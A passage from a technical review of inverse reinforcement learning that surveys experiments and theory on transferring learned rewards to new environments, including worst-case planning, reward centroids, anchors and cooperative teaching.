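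Every method had 50 recordings. The fixed observer saw all of them in the unaltered environment, and the other observers divided them equally among five environments, or ten in the maze. Kleine Buening and colleagues used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's and extracts a reward from the network. When they used several environments, they learned one shared reward for each state and a separate shaping term for each environment. They then trained a new policy with the learned reward in every test environment and scored it under the true reward, on a scale where 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches the expert.

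| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One fixed environment | Copying the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | 27 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |
| Ant | −86 | −95 | −97 | 69 |

(For copying on Hopper, the paper's shorter table has −6 instead of 27. The −6 is probably a slip, because the same entry appears for another method on HalfCheetah.)

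Leaving Ant aside, chosen environments did better than a single one in every task, most clearly in the maze and on Hopper, where the gap was about three standard errors. The evidence that choosing environments is better than drawing them at random is weaker, since random environments did at least as well on Hopper and HalfCheetah. Where chosen environments did better, the gap was no more than about one and a half standard errors, with five runs in the maze and ten in the other tasks. In the maze, though, random environments were hardly better than a single one, so using more environments didn't guarantee an improvement.

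Kleine Buening and colleagues also increased the number of recordings in the maze. The fixed observer, whose recordings all came from the same environment, showed no significant improvement on the demonstration environments. The observer with chosen environments improved steadily up to 25 recordings, then levelled off at about 65 per cent of the expert's performance.

In the unaltered maze, the expert collected the right target first, then the middle one, then the left. One reward learned from these recordings went wrong because it rewarded the agent for collecting the targets in that order. If a wall cuts off the right target, this reward penalizes the agent for collecting the others. The reward learned from chosen environments didn't depend on the order.

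Swimmer and Ant are exceptions for different reasons. On Swimmer, a policy copied from the unaltered environment did better in the test environments than the experts trained there, so those experts can't have been optimal and scores can exceed 100. The changes to gravity and the body therefore required little new behaviour, so a learned reward could add little. On Ant, all the learned rewards produced policies worse than random behaviour. The adversarial method was already known to fail on the standard version of this task, and adding environments didn't fix the problem.

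These tasks are much larger than Amin and Singh's grid, but the experts are still simulated, and a low score may mean either that the environments provided too little information or that the learning method used it poorly. Kleine Buening and colleagues found the adversarial method unstable. Their way of choosing environments also takes a lot of computation, because the number of policies it has to train grows with the square of the number of rounds.

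Nitschke and colleagues (2024), in *AMBER*, also report better reward learning from environments that their algorithm generates to be informative. *ConTraIRL* (2026) studies a related problem in which both the goal and the dynamics vary. The learner sees demonstrations for several pairings of goal and dynamics and must learn a reward for a new pairing whose goal and dynamics each appeared in other pairings. In four MuJoCo tasks, its method earned the highest return of those compared, and it improved returns and success rates in simulated assistive robotics. Because the goal changes between demonstrations, these results don't show how well a learner can identify a single, constant reward from several environments.

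### A thousand new environments

Villin and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2024 study, returned to small problems where they could compute every policy exactly. Each problem had 20 states and 5 actions, and the reward could depend on both, so there were 100 unknown reward values. The observer could watch an entropy-regularized expert in 10 training environments and received 100 recordings in total. Villin and colleagues then planned with the learned reward in 1,000 new environments and recorded the largest loss, measured under the expert's true objective. The table gives this loss multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

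| Method | Uniformly diverse training set | Arbitrarily diverse training set |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection from the first round | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection after an initial tour | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| The rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
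| One robust policy from several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

With either training set, the reward learned in one environment did worse than copying the expert. One likely reason is that the method, much like Ng and Russell's penalty, sets to zero any part of the reward that cannot be learned from the environment, and the planner then uses those zeros as if they were the true values. The policy in the last row comes from an imitation method that learns no reward but had recordings from several environments. On the uniformly diverse sets, it came much closer to the best methods than the reward from a single environment did.

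On these sets, taking the environments in turn worked almost as well as choosing them with the active rule. On the arbitrarily diverse sets, the active rule cut the loss by about a third, while taking the environments in turn did only slightly better than copying. The active rule mostly chose the five environments most similar to the rest and the most isolated one on those diverse sets.

Villin and colleagues also tested the rewards in the training environments. When the environments were equivalent, meaning that a reward learned in one transfers perfectly to the others, all the methods did about equally well, and copying was still competitive. As the environments became more diverse, the methods that used only one of them stopped improving, however many recordings they had.

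The standard errors are tiny, so the ranking of the methods is clear, but the absolute losses from a wrong reward were small in these problems. In the worst case, the reward learned in one environment lost 0.18 with the uniformly diverse training sets and 0.24 with the arbitrarily diverse ones. By comparison, if the squares of the 100 rewards add up to 1, the largest total the set-up allows, the average reward is about 0.09. An agent acting at random for the 100 steps of a recording then collects about 9. The expert was also fairly noisy, and an agent that often takes inferior actions anyway loses less from a mistaken reward.

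The names of the training sets are somewhat misleading. Villin and colleagues measure how much two environments differ by the angles between the sets of reward changes that each leaves undetermined. The smallest angle is always zero, because no environment reveals a constant added to the reward. If the second-smallest is also zero, the two environments share some other undetermined change, and watching the expert in both won't resolve it. The researchers aimed for a second-smallest angle of 45 degrees in the uniformly diverse sets, but the average was under 2, compared with about 33 in the arbitrarily diverse sets.

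By this measure, the arbitrarily diverse sets should have revealed more about the reward, but every method in the table did worse with them. The angles compare only two environments at a time, and ten environments together can remove blind spots that remain with any two of them. The angles also describe what unlimited data would reveal, but the observer had only 100 recordings. Even the methods that used only one environment did worse, and that must be due to the individual environments rather than how they complement one another. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether greater diversity helps or hurts transfer to new environments.

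The expert in these tests behaved exactly as the observer assumed. The observer knew how noisy the expert was, and the features could express any reward. The results therefore show how much changing the environment can help in problems with 20 states when there is no other source of error.

### Mazes with no way out

Villin and colleagues' last test used 100 mazes on a 7-by-7 grid, with three goals of different value and an action for waiting. With active selection from the first round, the observer reached the same worst-case loss with 20 recordings of the expert as it did with 100 when it took the mazes in turn. Each recording came from one maze, so a reward learned from at most 20 mazes worked about as well across all 100 as one learned from 100 recordings.

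In practice, the initial tour required by their theory only delayed progress. When the tour took up a third of the recordings, the observer needed about 60 recordings to catch up. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, a tour of that length raised the final loss in the training environments by roughly 15 per cent, and using all the recordings for the tour roughly tripled it. The theoretical requirement seems far stricter than these small problems need.

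Villin and colleagues also tried choosing every environment in advance, as a laboratory might have to do. In the problems with 20 states, this worked nearly as well as choosing along the way, but in the mazes it was worse than taking turns. The best next maze depends on where the goals seem to be, and an observer who chooses all the mazes in advance has no estimate of that.

About a third of the mazes had no route to any goal, and the active rule often selected these. Kleine Buening and colleagues had considered demonstrations in such mazes wasted. Villin and colleagues explain that in an open maze with every goal walled off, their expert chooses evenly among its actions, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same. The observer can then rule out rewards on many squares at once.

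This only works if the expert's noise follows the assumed model. A strictly optimal expert with nothing to gain might walk to one corner and stay there, which would look like a preference for that corner. The simulated expert also knows from the start that it can't reach a goal. A person who didn't know this might spend the whole recording looking for a way out, and an observer using this model would treat the search as evidence of which squares the person likes.

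## What can be done when only one environment is available?

Villin and colleagues point out that a robotics laboratory can easily change the mass or friction of the objects a robot handles, while every new demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. An observer working from hospital records or last year's traffic recordings cannot go back and change the environment that produced them. That observer has to make an assumption to replace the missing comparisons between environments, or plan in a way that allows for what the data cannot determine.

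### Staying close to the observed environment

The simplest precaution is to use a learned reward only in environments similar to the one that produced it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how similar they have to be when the expert is entropy-regularized. In each environment, certain changes to the reward leave such an expert's policy as it was. If the old and new environments have nearly the same undetectable changes, an error that the observer couldn't see in the old one does little damage in the new one. The largest principal angle $\theta_{\max}$ between the two sets of changes measures the mismatch, and the loss in the new environment is at most

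$$\frac{2}{\eta}\max\left\{\frac{2\hat\epsilon}{\sigma},\; D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}\right\}.$$

Here $\hat\epsilon$ is how far the expert's policy falls short of the best one under the learned reward, and $D$ is the largest distance between two rewards that the observer considers possible. The constants $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the environment and the type of regularization. More demonstrations reduce only $\hat\epsilon$, so beyond some point the angle alone determines the guarantee.

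If the commuter's reward may depend on her action, the angle is 7.5 degrees when roadworks cut her chance of getting home from 0.75 to 0.5, and 18.6 degrees when they cut it to 0.2. The second term of the bound is about six times as large for the heavier roadworks.

The guarantee is hard to use in practice. With the usual entropy bonus, the known value of $\sigma$ shrinks exponentially as the expert plans further ahead, so the observer may need an extremely accurate fit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe their conditions as sufficient for the worst case and leave open whether they are necessary. Their main experiment involved learning from two experts in gridworlds with different winds, so it tests a companion result for two environments instead of this guarantee.

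They also don't expect a similar guarantee for Ng and Russell's strictly optimal expert, and the commuter example shows why. With rewards of 0 for the office and 1 for home, a road reward of −2.98 is in the feasible set. If the chance of getting home drops from 0.75 to 0.74, an agent with this reward stays at the office, while the commuter, whose road reward is −1, still sets off and is better off by 1.98. Such a small change is enough because the learned reward was close to the point where the best action changes.

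### Fixing one reward in every state

If the new environment is known in advance, an observer can collect data about its transitions even without demonstrations there. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues study this case in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), again with an entropy-regularized expert. One environment leaves one number per state undetermined. To determine these numbers, the observer picks an anchor, such as "no treatment" in a medical problem, and specifies its reward in every state.

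This is enough to determine the rest. Write $a_0$ for the anchor action and $g(s)$ for its assumed reward. The earlier formula for the reward of an entropy-regularized expert then becomes

$$V(s) = g(s) - \alpha\log\pi(a_0\mid s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P_{a_0}(s,s')\,V(s'),$$

which is an ordinary Bellman equation with exactly one solution. Once the observer has $V$, the formula gives the rewards of all the other actions.

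The accuracy of the result depends on the anchor. If the observer correctly enters 0, −1 and 1 as the commuter's rewards for heading for the office, the method recovers her true reward and predicts that she will stay put during the roadworks. If the observer assumes instead that heading for the office always earns 0, the method returns −0.8, −0.08 and 0.96 for heading home from the three states. This reward fits her old behaviour perfectly, but during the roadworks an agent that plans with it sets off, expecting to gain 0.73, and loses 0.44. Hao and colleagues say they aren't trying to resolve the ambiguity, only to analyse what happens after someone has chosen an anchor.

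Their guarantees also require coverage, meaning that the data must include the states and actions that the best policy in the new environment would use. The bounds get worse as those states and actions become rarer. If D were the best destination in the altered four-state environment, recordings from the original one would contain no visits to D, and the bound would be infinite.

Given an anchor and good coverage, the remaining problem is error from limited data. The obvious procedure estimates the reward and then plans with it, so any error in the estimate carries over into the plan. Hao and colleagues instead solve both sets of equations together, so a poor fit to the old environment has no first-order effect on the new values. For either procedure, the guaranteed bound on the loss is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving the bound takes sixteen times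 as much data.

They compared the procedures in a sepsis simulator with 128 states and 8 treatment combinations. With 2,500 expert episodes and 25,000 episodes from the altered simulator, solving the equations together cut the mean squared error in the state values from 83.4 to 6.7. The loss of the resulting policy barely changed, from 0.171 to 0.168. Both procedures used "no treatment" as the anchor, so the comparison doesn't test that choice.

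### Averaging over the feasible set

An observer with no anchor still has to pick a reward from the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, describe margin maximization as a heuristic justified mainly for imitation. They want a rule that is better justified in new environments, and propose choosing the policy with the smallest average loss over the feasible rewards. Since a policy's value is linear in the reward, this is the same as planning with the average reward.

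The average depends on how one weights the candidates. Ramachandran and Amir gave equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that even this equal weighting favours some policies over others before the observer has seen any behaviour. For example, the commuter's policy is one of eight, so an even split would give it 12.5 per cent of the possible rewards, but it is optimal for about 29 per cent of them.

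They therefore replace the limits on rewards with limits on the values and Q-value gaps that the rewards produce, chosen so that every policy gets an equal share. For an optimal expert, the average, or centroid, of the feasible set is then 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other action in the states she visits. For an entropy-regularized expert, it is $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, up to units and zero point.

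The second formula is the reward discussed earlier, which fits perfectly but only reproduces the expert's old policy. The first has much the same effect. An agent that earns 1 whenever it does what the commuter used to do will head for home in any traffic. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that their centroids favour replaying the expert's actions, and they illustrate this with simulations on a board where the arrow actions have swapped directions. So trying to add no information to the demonstrations leads to something close to imitation, as one should perhaps expect.

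The centroid has advantages over plain copying. It gives a planner some guidance when a new constraint blocks the expert's route, and the observer can estimate it from recordings alone, without knowing the transition probabilities. If an optimal expert visits 100 states, each with a probability of at least 0.1 of appearing in any one recording, 76 recordings are enough to find the centroid exactly with 95 per cent confidence. However, the equal shares in the observed environment may not hold in another, so the choice of weights depends on where the observer watched the expert.

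### Preparing for the worst reward

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, take a more defensive approach. Whatever the observer wants to use the reward for, they choose the output $x$ whose loss is smallest under the least favourable reward in the feasible set $K$:

$$\min_x\ \max_{R\in K}\ \text{loss}(R,x).$$

The example of the commuter and the roadworks shows how the rules differ. Her rewards for the office and home are again fixed at 0 and 1, so the observer knows only that the road reward lies between −3 and 1.

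| Rule | What the agent does at the office | Loss under her true reward | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | sets off | 0.44 | 4.9 |
| Centroid with equal shares for policies | sets off | 0.44 | 4.9 |
| Equal weight for every road reward | stays | 0 | 4.0 |
| Smallest worst-case loss | sets off with probability 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.2 |

The margin rule sends the agent into the roadworks at every $\lambda$ that gives a non-zero reward. Giving equal weight to every road reward leads to the right decision, but only because the midpoint of the range happens to be her true reward. Under the worst-case rule, the agent makes one random draw at the start, and its largest possible loss is less than half of what it would risk by copying her. This rule requires no assumption about which rewards are likely.

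For planning problems, the worst-case rule is generally hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli give an efficient algorithm, Rob-ReL, for the easier task of estimating how much better one policy is than another for the person. It finds the largest and smallest differences that the feasible set allows, then returns the midpoint as its estimate and half the range as the possible error.

In their example, a fictional Alice values three objects on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and the true difference between two policies is 0.39. After one demonstration and five comparisons, the difference could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm returns 0.20, which could be off by up to 0.82, while an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could be off by up to 1.64. The estimate is good, but the range includes zero, so the feedback doesn't show which policy Alice prefers.

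I find the reported error more useful than the midpoint.

In the altered four-state environment, where the agent must choose between C and D, the difference between their rewards could be anything from −2 to 2. The worst-case method estimates the difference as 0 with a possible error of 2, which shows that either state could be better. Ng and Russell's program sends the agent to D without indicating this uncertainty.

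### Restricting what the reward can depend on

Assumptions about the form of the reward can shrink the feasible set itself. The best-known example is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Without restrictions, the network that this method trains to recognize the expert learns a reward close to $\log\pi(a\mid s)$. According to Lazzati and Metelli, Fu and colleagues added assumptions because they saw that this reward could fail in new environments.

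Their network scores a step from $s$ to $s'$ as

$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The term $g$ is the reward, and $h$ absorbs any potential shaping, so the observer keeps only $g$ after training. This $g$ matches the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, actions have deterministic outcomes, and the environment links all the states through shared predecessors. The last condition is the same as Cao and colleagues' condition for deterministic actions, which the four-state environment fails.

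Fu and colleagues tested transfer in a maze whose opening moved to the other side, and on a simulated four-legged robot that lost the use of two legs. In the maze, the state-only reward trained a policy almost as good as one trained on the true reward. It also worked on the robot, though less well. Rewards that could depend on actions failed in both tests. Later results, including those Kleine Buening and colleagues got from a single environment, have been less encouraging.

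Ng and Russell's method also uses rewards that depend only on the state, but this restriction isn't enough, because their expert is strictly optimal and so never reveals how strong her preferences are.

*BC-IRL* (Szot et al., 2023) changes the training objective instead. Maximum-entropy methods raise the reward around the demonstrations and lower it elsewhere, so the learned reward can be a poor guide in states the expert never visited. BC-IRL adjusts the reward so that a policy trained on it reproduces the demonstrations more closely. Szot and colleagues tested it on robotic control tasks with new starting positions and goals, and report more than twice the success rate of earlier methods in the harder tests.

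Those tests mainly concern unfamiliar situations, and the objective can't resolve the ambiguity about new dynamics. Two rewards that lead to the same policy in the training environment reproduce the demonstrations equally well, so the method has no basis for selecting the true one. Any gain comes from the network's tendency to extend some rewards more smoothly than others.

In 2024, Ovinnikov and colleagues looked for additional information in the differences between demonstrators. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* adds a penalty that favours rewards that explain every group of demonstrations equally well. Suppose several drivers want to get home quickly, but only some habitually keep left. The penalty discourages a reward for keeping left because that reward fits only some of the drivers. In the paper's tests, policies trained on the resulting rewards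 did better when the dynamics changed.

This method needs groups that differ in how driving and congestion occur together. If all the drivers use the same congested road, the two coincide in every group, and a reward that gives negative weight to the wrong one is just as invariant as the true reward. The drivers must also have the same underlying reward, or the penalty may remove a real preference that only some of them have.

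### Planning around what the data leave open

An agent can keep many candidate rewards instead of choosing one, and avoid plans that would be disastrous under some of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed this in *Inverse Reward Design* in 2017. They start from a reward function that a designer wrote for a training environment, rather than from demonstrations, but they address the same problem: one environment leaves many rewards possible. They treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, assuming it leads to good behaviour where the designer tested it.

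Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote, $w$ the weights the designer actually cares about, and $\mu(\tilde w)$ the feature expectations that result from planning with $\tilde w$ in the training environment. The model is

$$P(\tilde w\mid w)\propto e^{\beta\, w\cdot\mu(\tilde w)}.$$

In their example, a designer trains a robot on terrain with grass and dirt paths and never thinks of lava. The training terrain contains no lava, so lava's entry in $\mu(\tilde w)$ is zero for every reward the designer could have written. The true weight on lava therefore has no effect on the probability of the written reward, and the robot learns nothing about lava from that reward. When lava appears later, the robot chooses the path with the best worst-case return over a sample of plausible rewards, which takes it around the lava. A robot that takes the written reward literally treats lava as harmless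 and walks across it.

This kind of caution requires the candidate rewards to share a reference point. Behaviour doesn't determine the constant in a reward, so adding 10 to one candidate would fit the behaviour equally well but could stop that candidate from ever being the worst case. The robot also needs a feature that distinguishes lava from what it saw in training. If its sensors register lava as dirt, it will treat lava as familiar and have no reason to be cautious.

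The drawback of caution is that the robot also avoids new things that are good. Suppose an unfamiliar option is equally likely to be worth anything from −1 to 1, and the safe alternative is worth 0. The cautious robot always refuses the unfamiliar option, while an agent that could find out its true value first would gain 0.25 on average. In a large environment, almost every situation is new in some respect, so a robot that always prepares for the worst may do very little.

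### Letting the expert teach

If a person can help the robot learn, she needn't behave as she would on her own. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this situation as a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only she knows what it is. This gives the robot a reason to learn from her and the person a reason to choose informative actions.

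In one of their examples, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$. She goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that initially considers all values of $\theta$ equally likely would conclude from the two staples that she prefers staples, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Teaching the robot in this way gives her a higher total whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

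A teacher could also have helped in Kleine Buening and colleagues' fixed maze by visiting all three goals instead of just the nearest. But a teacher can take only the actions that the environment offers. No demonstration in the original four-state environment can show what D is worth, and nobody can separate driving from congestion on a road that is always congested.

The robot also has to interpret her behaviour as teaching. If it assumes ordinary optimal behaviour, it will see her walk past the nearest goal and infer that the goal is worth little. Working out the best joint strategy takes a lot of computation in all but small problems, and real people may be unsure of their own preferences or misjudge what a robot will infer. An observer limited to existing recordings can't use this approach, because the people in them were trying to get home, not to teach.
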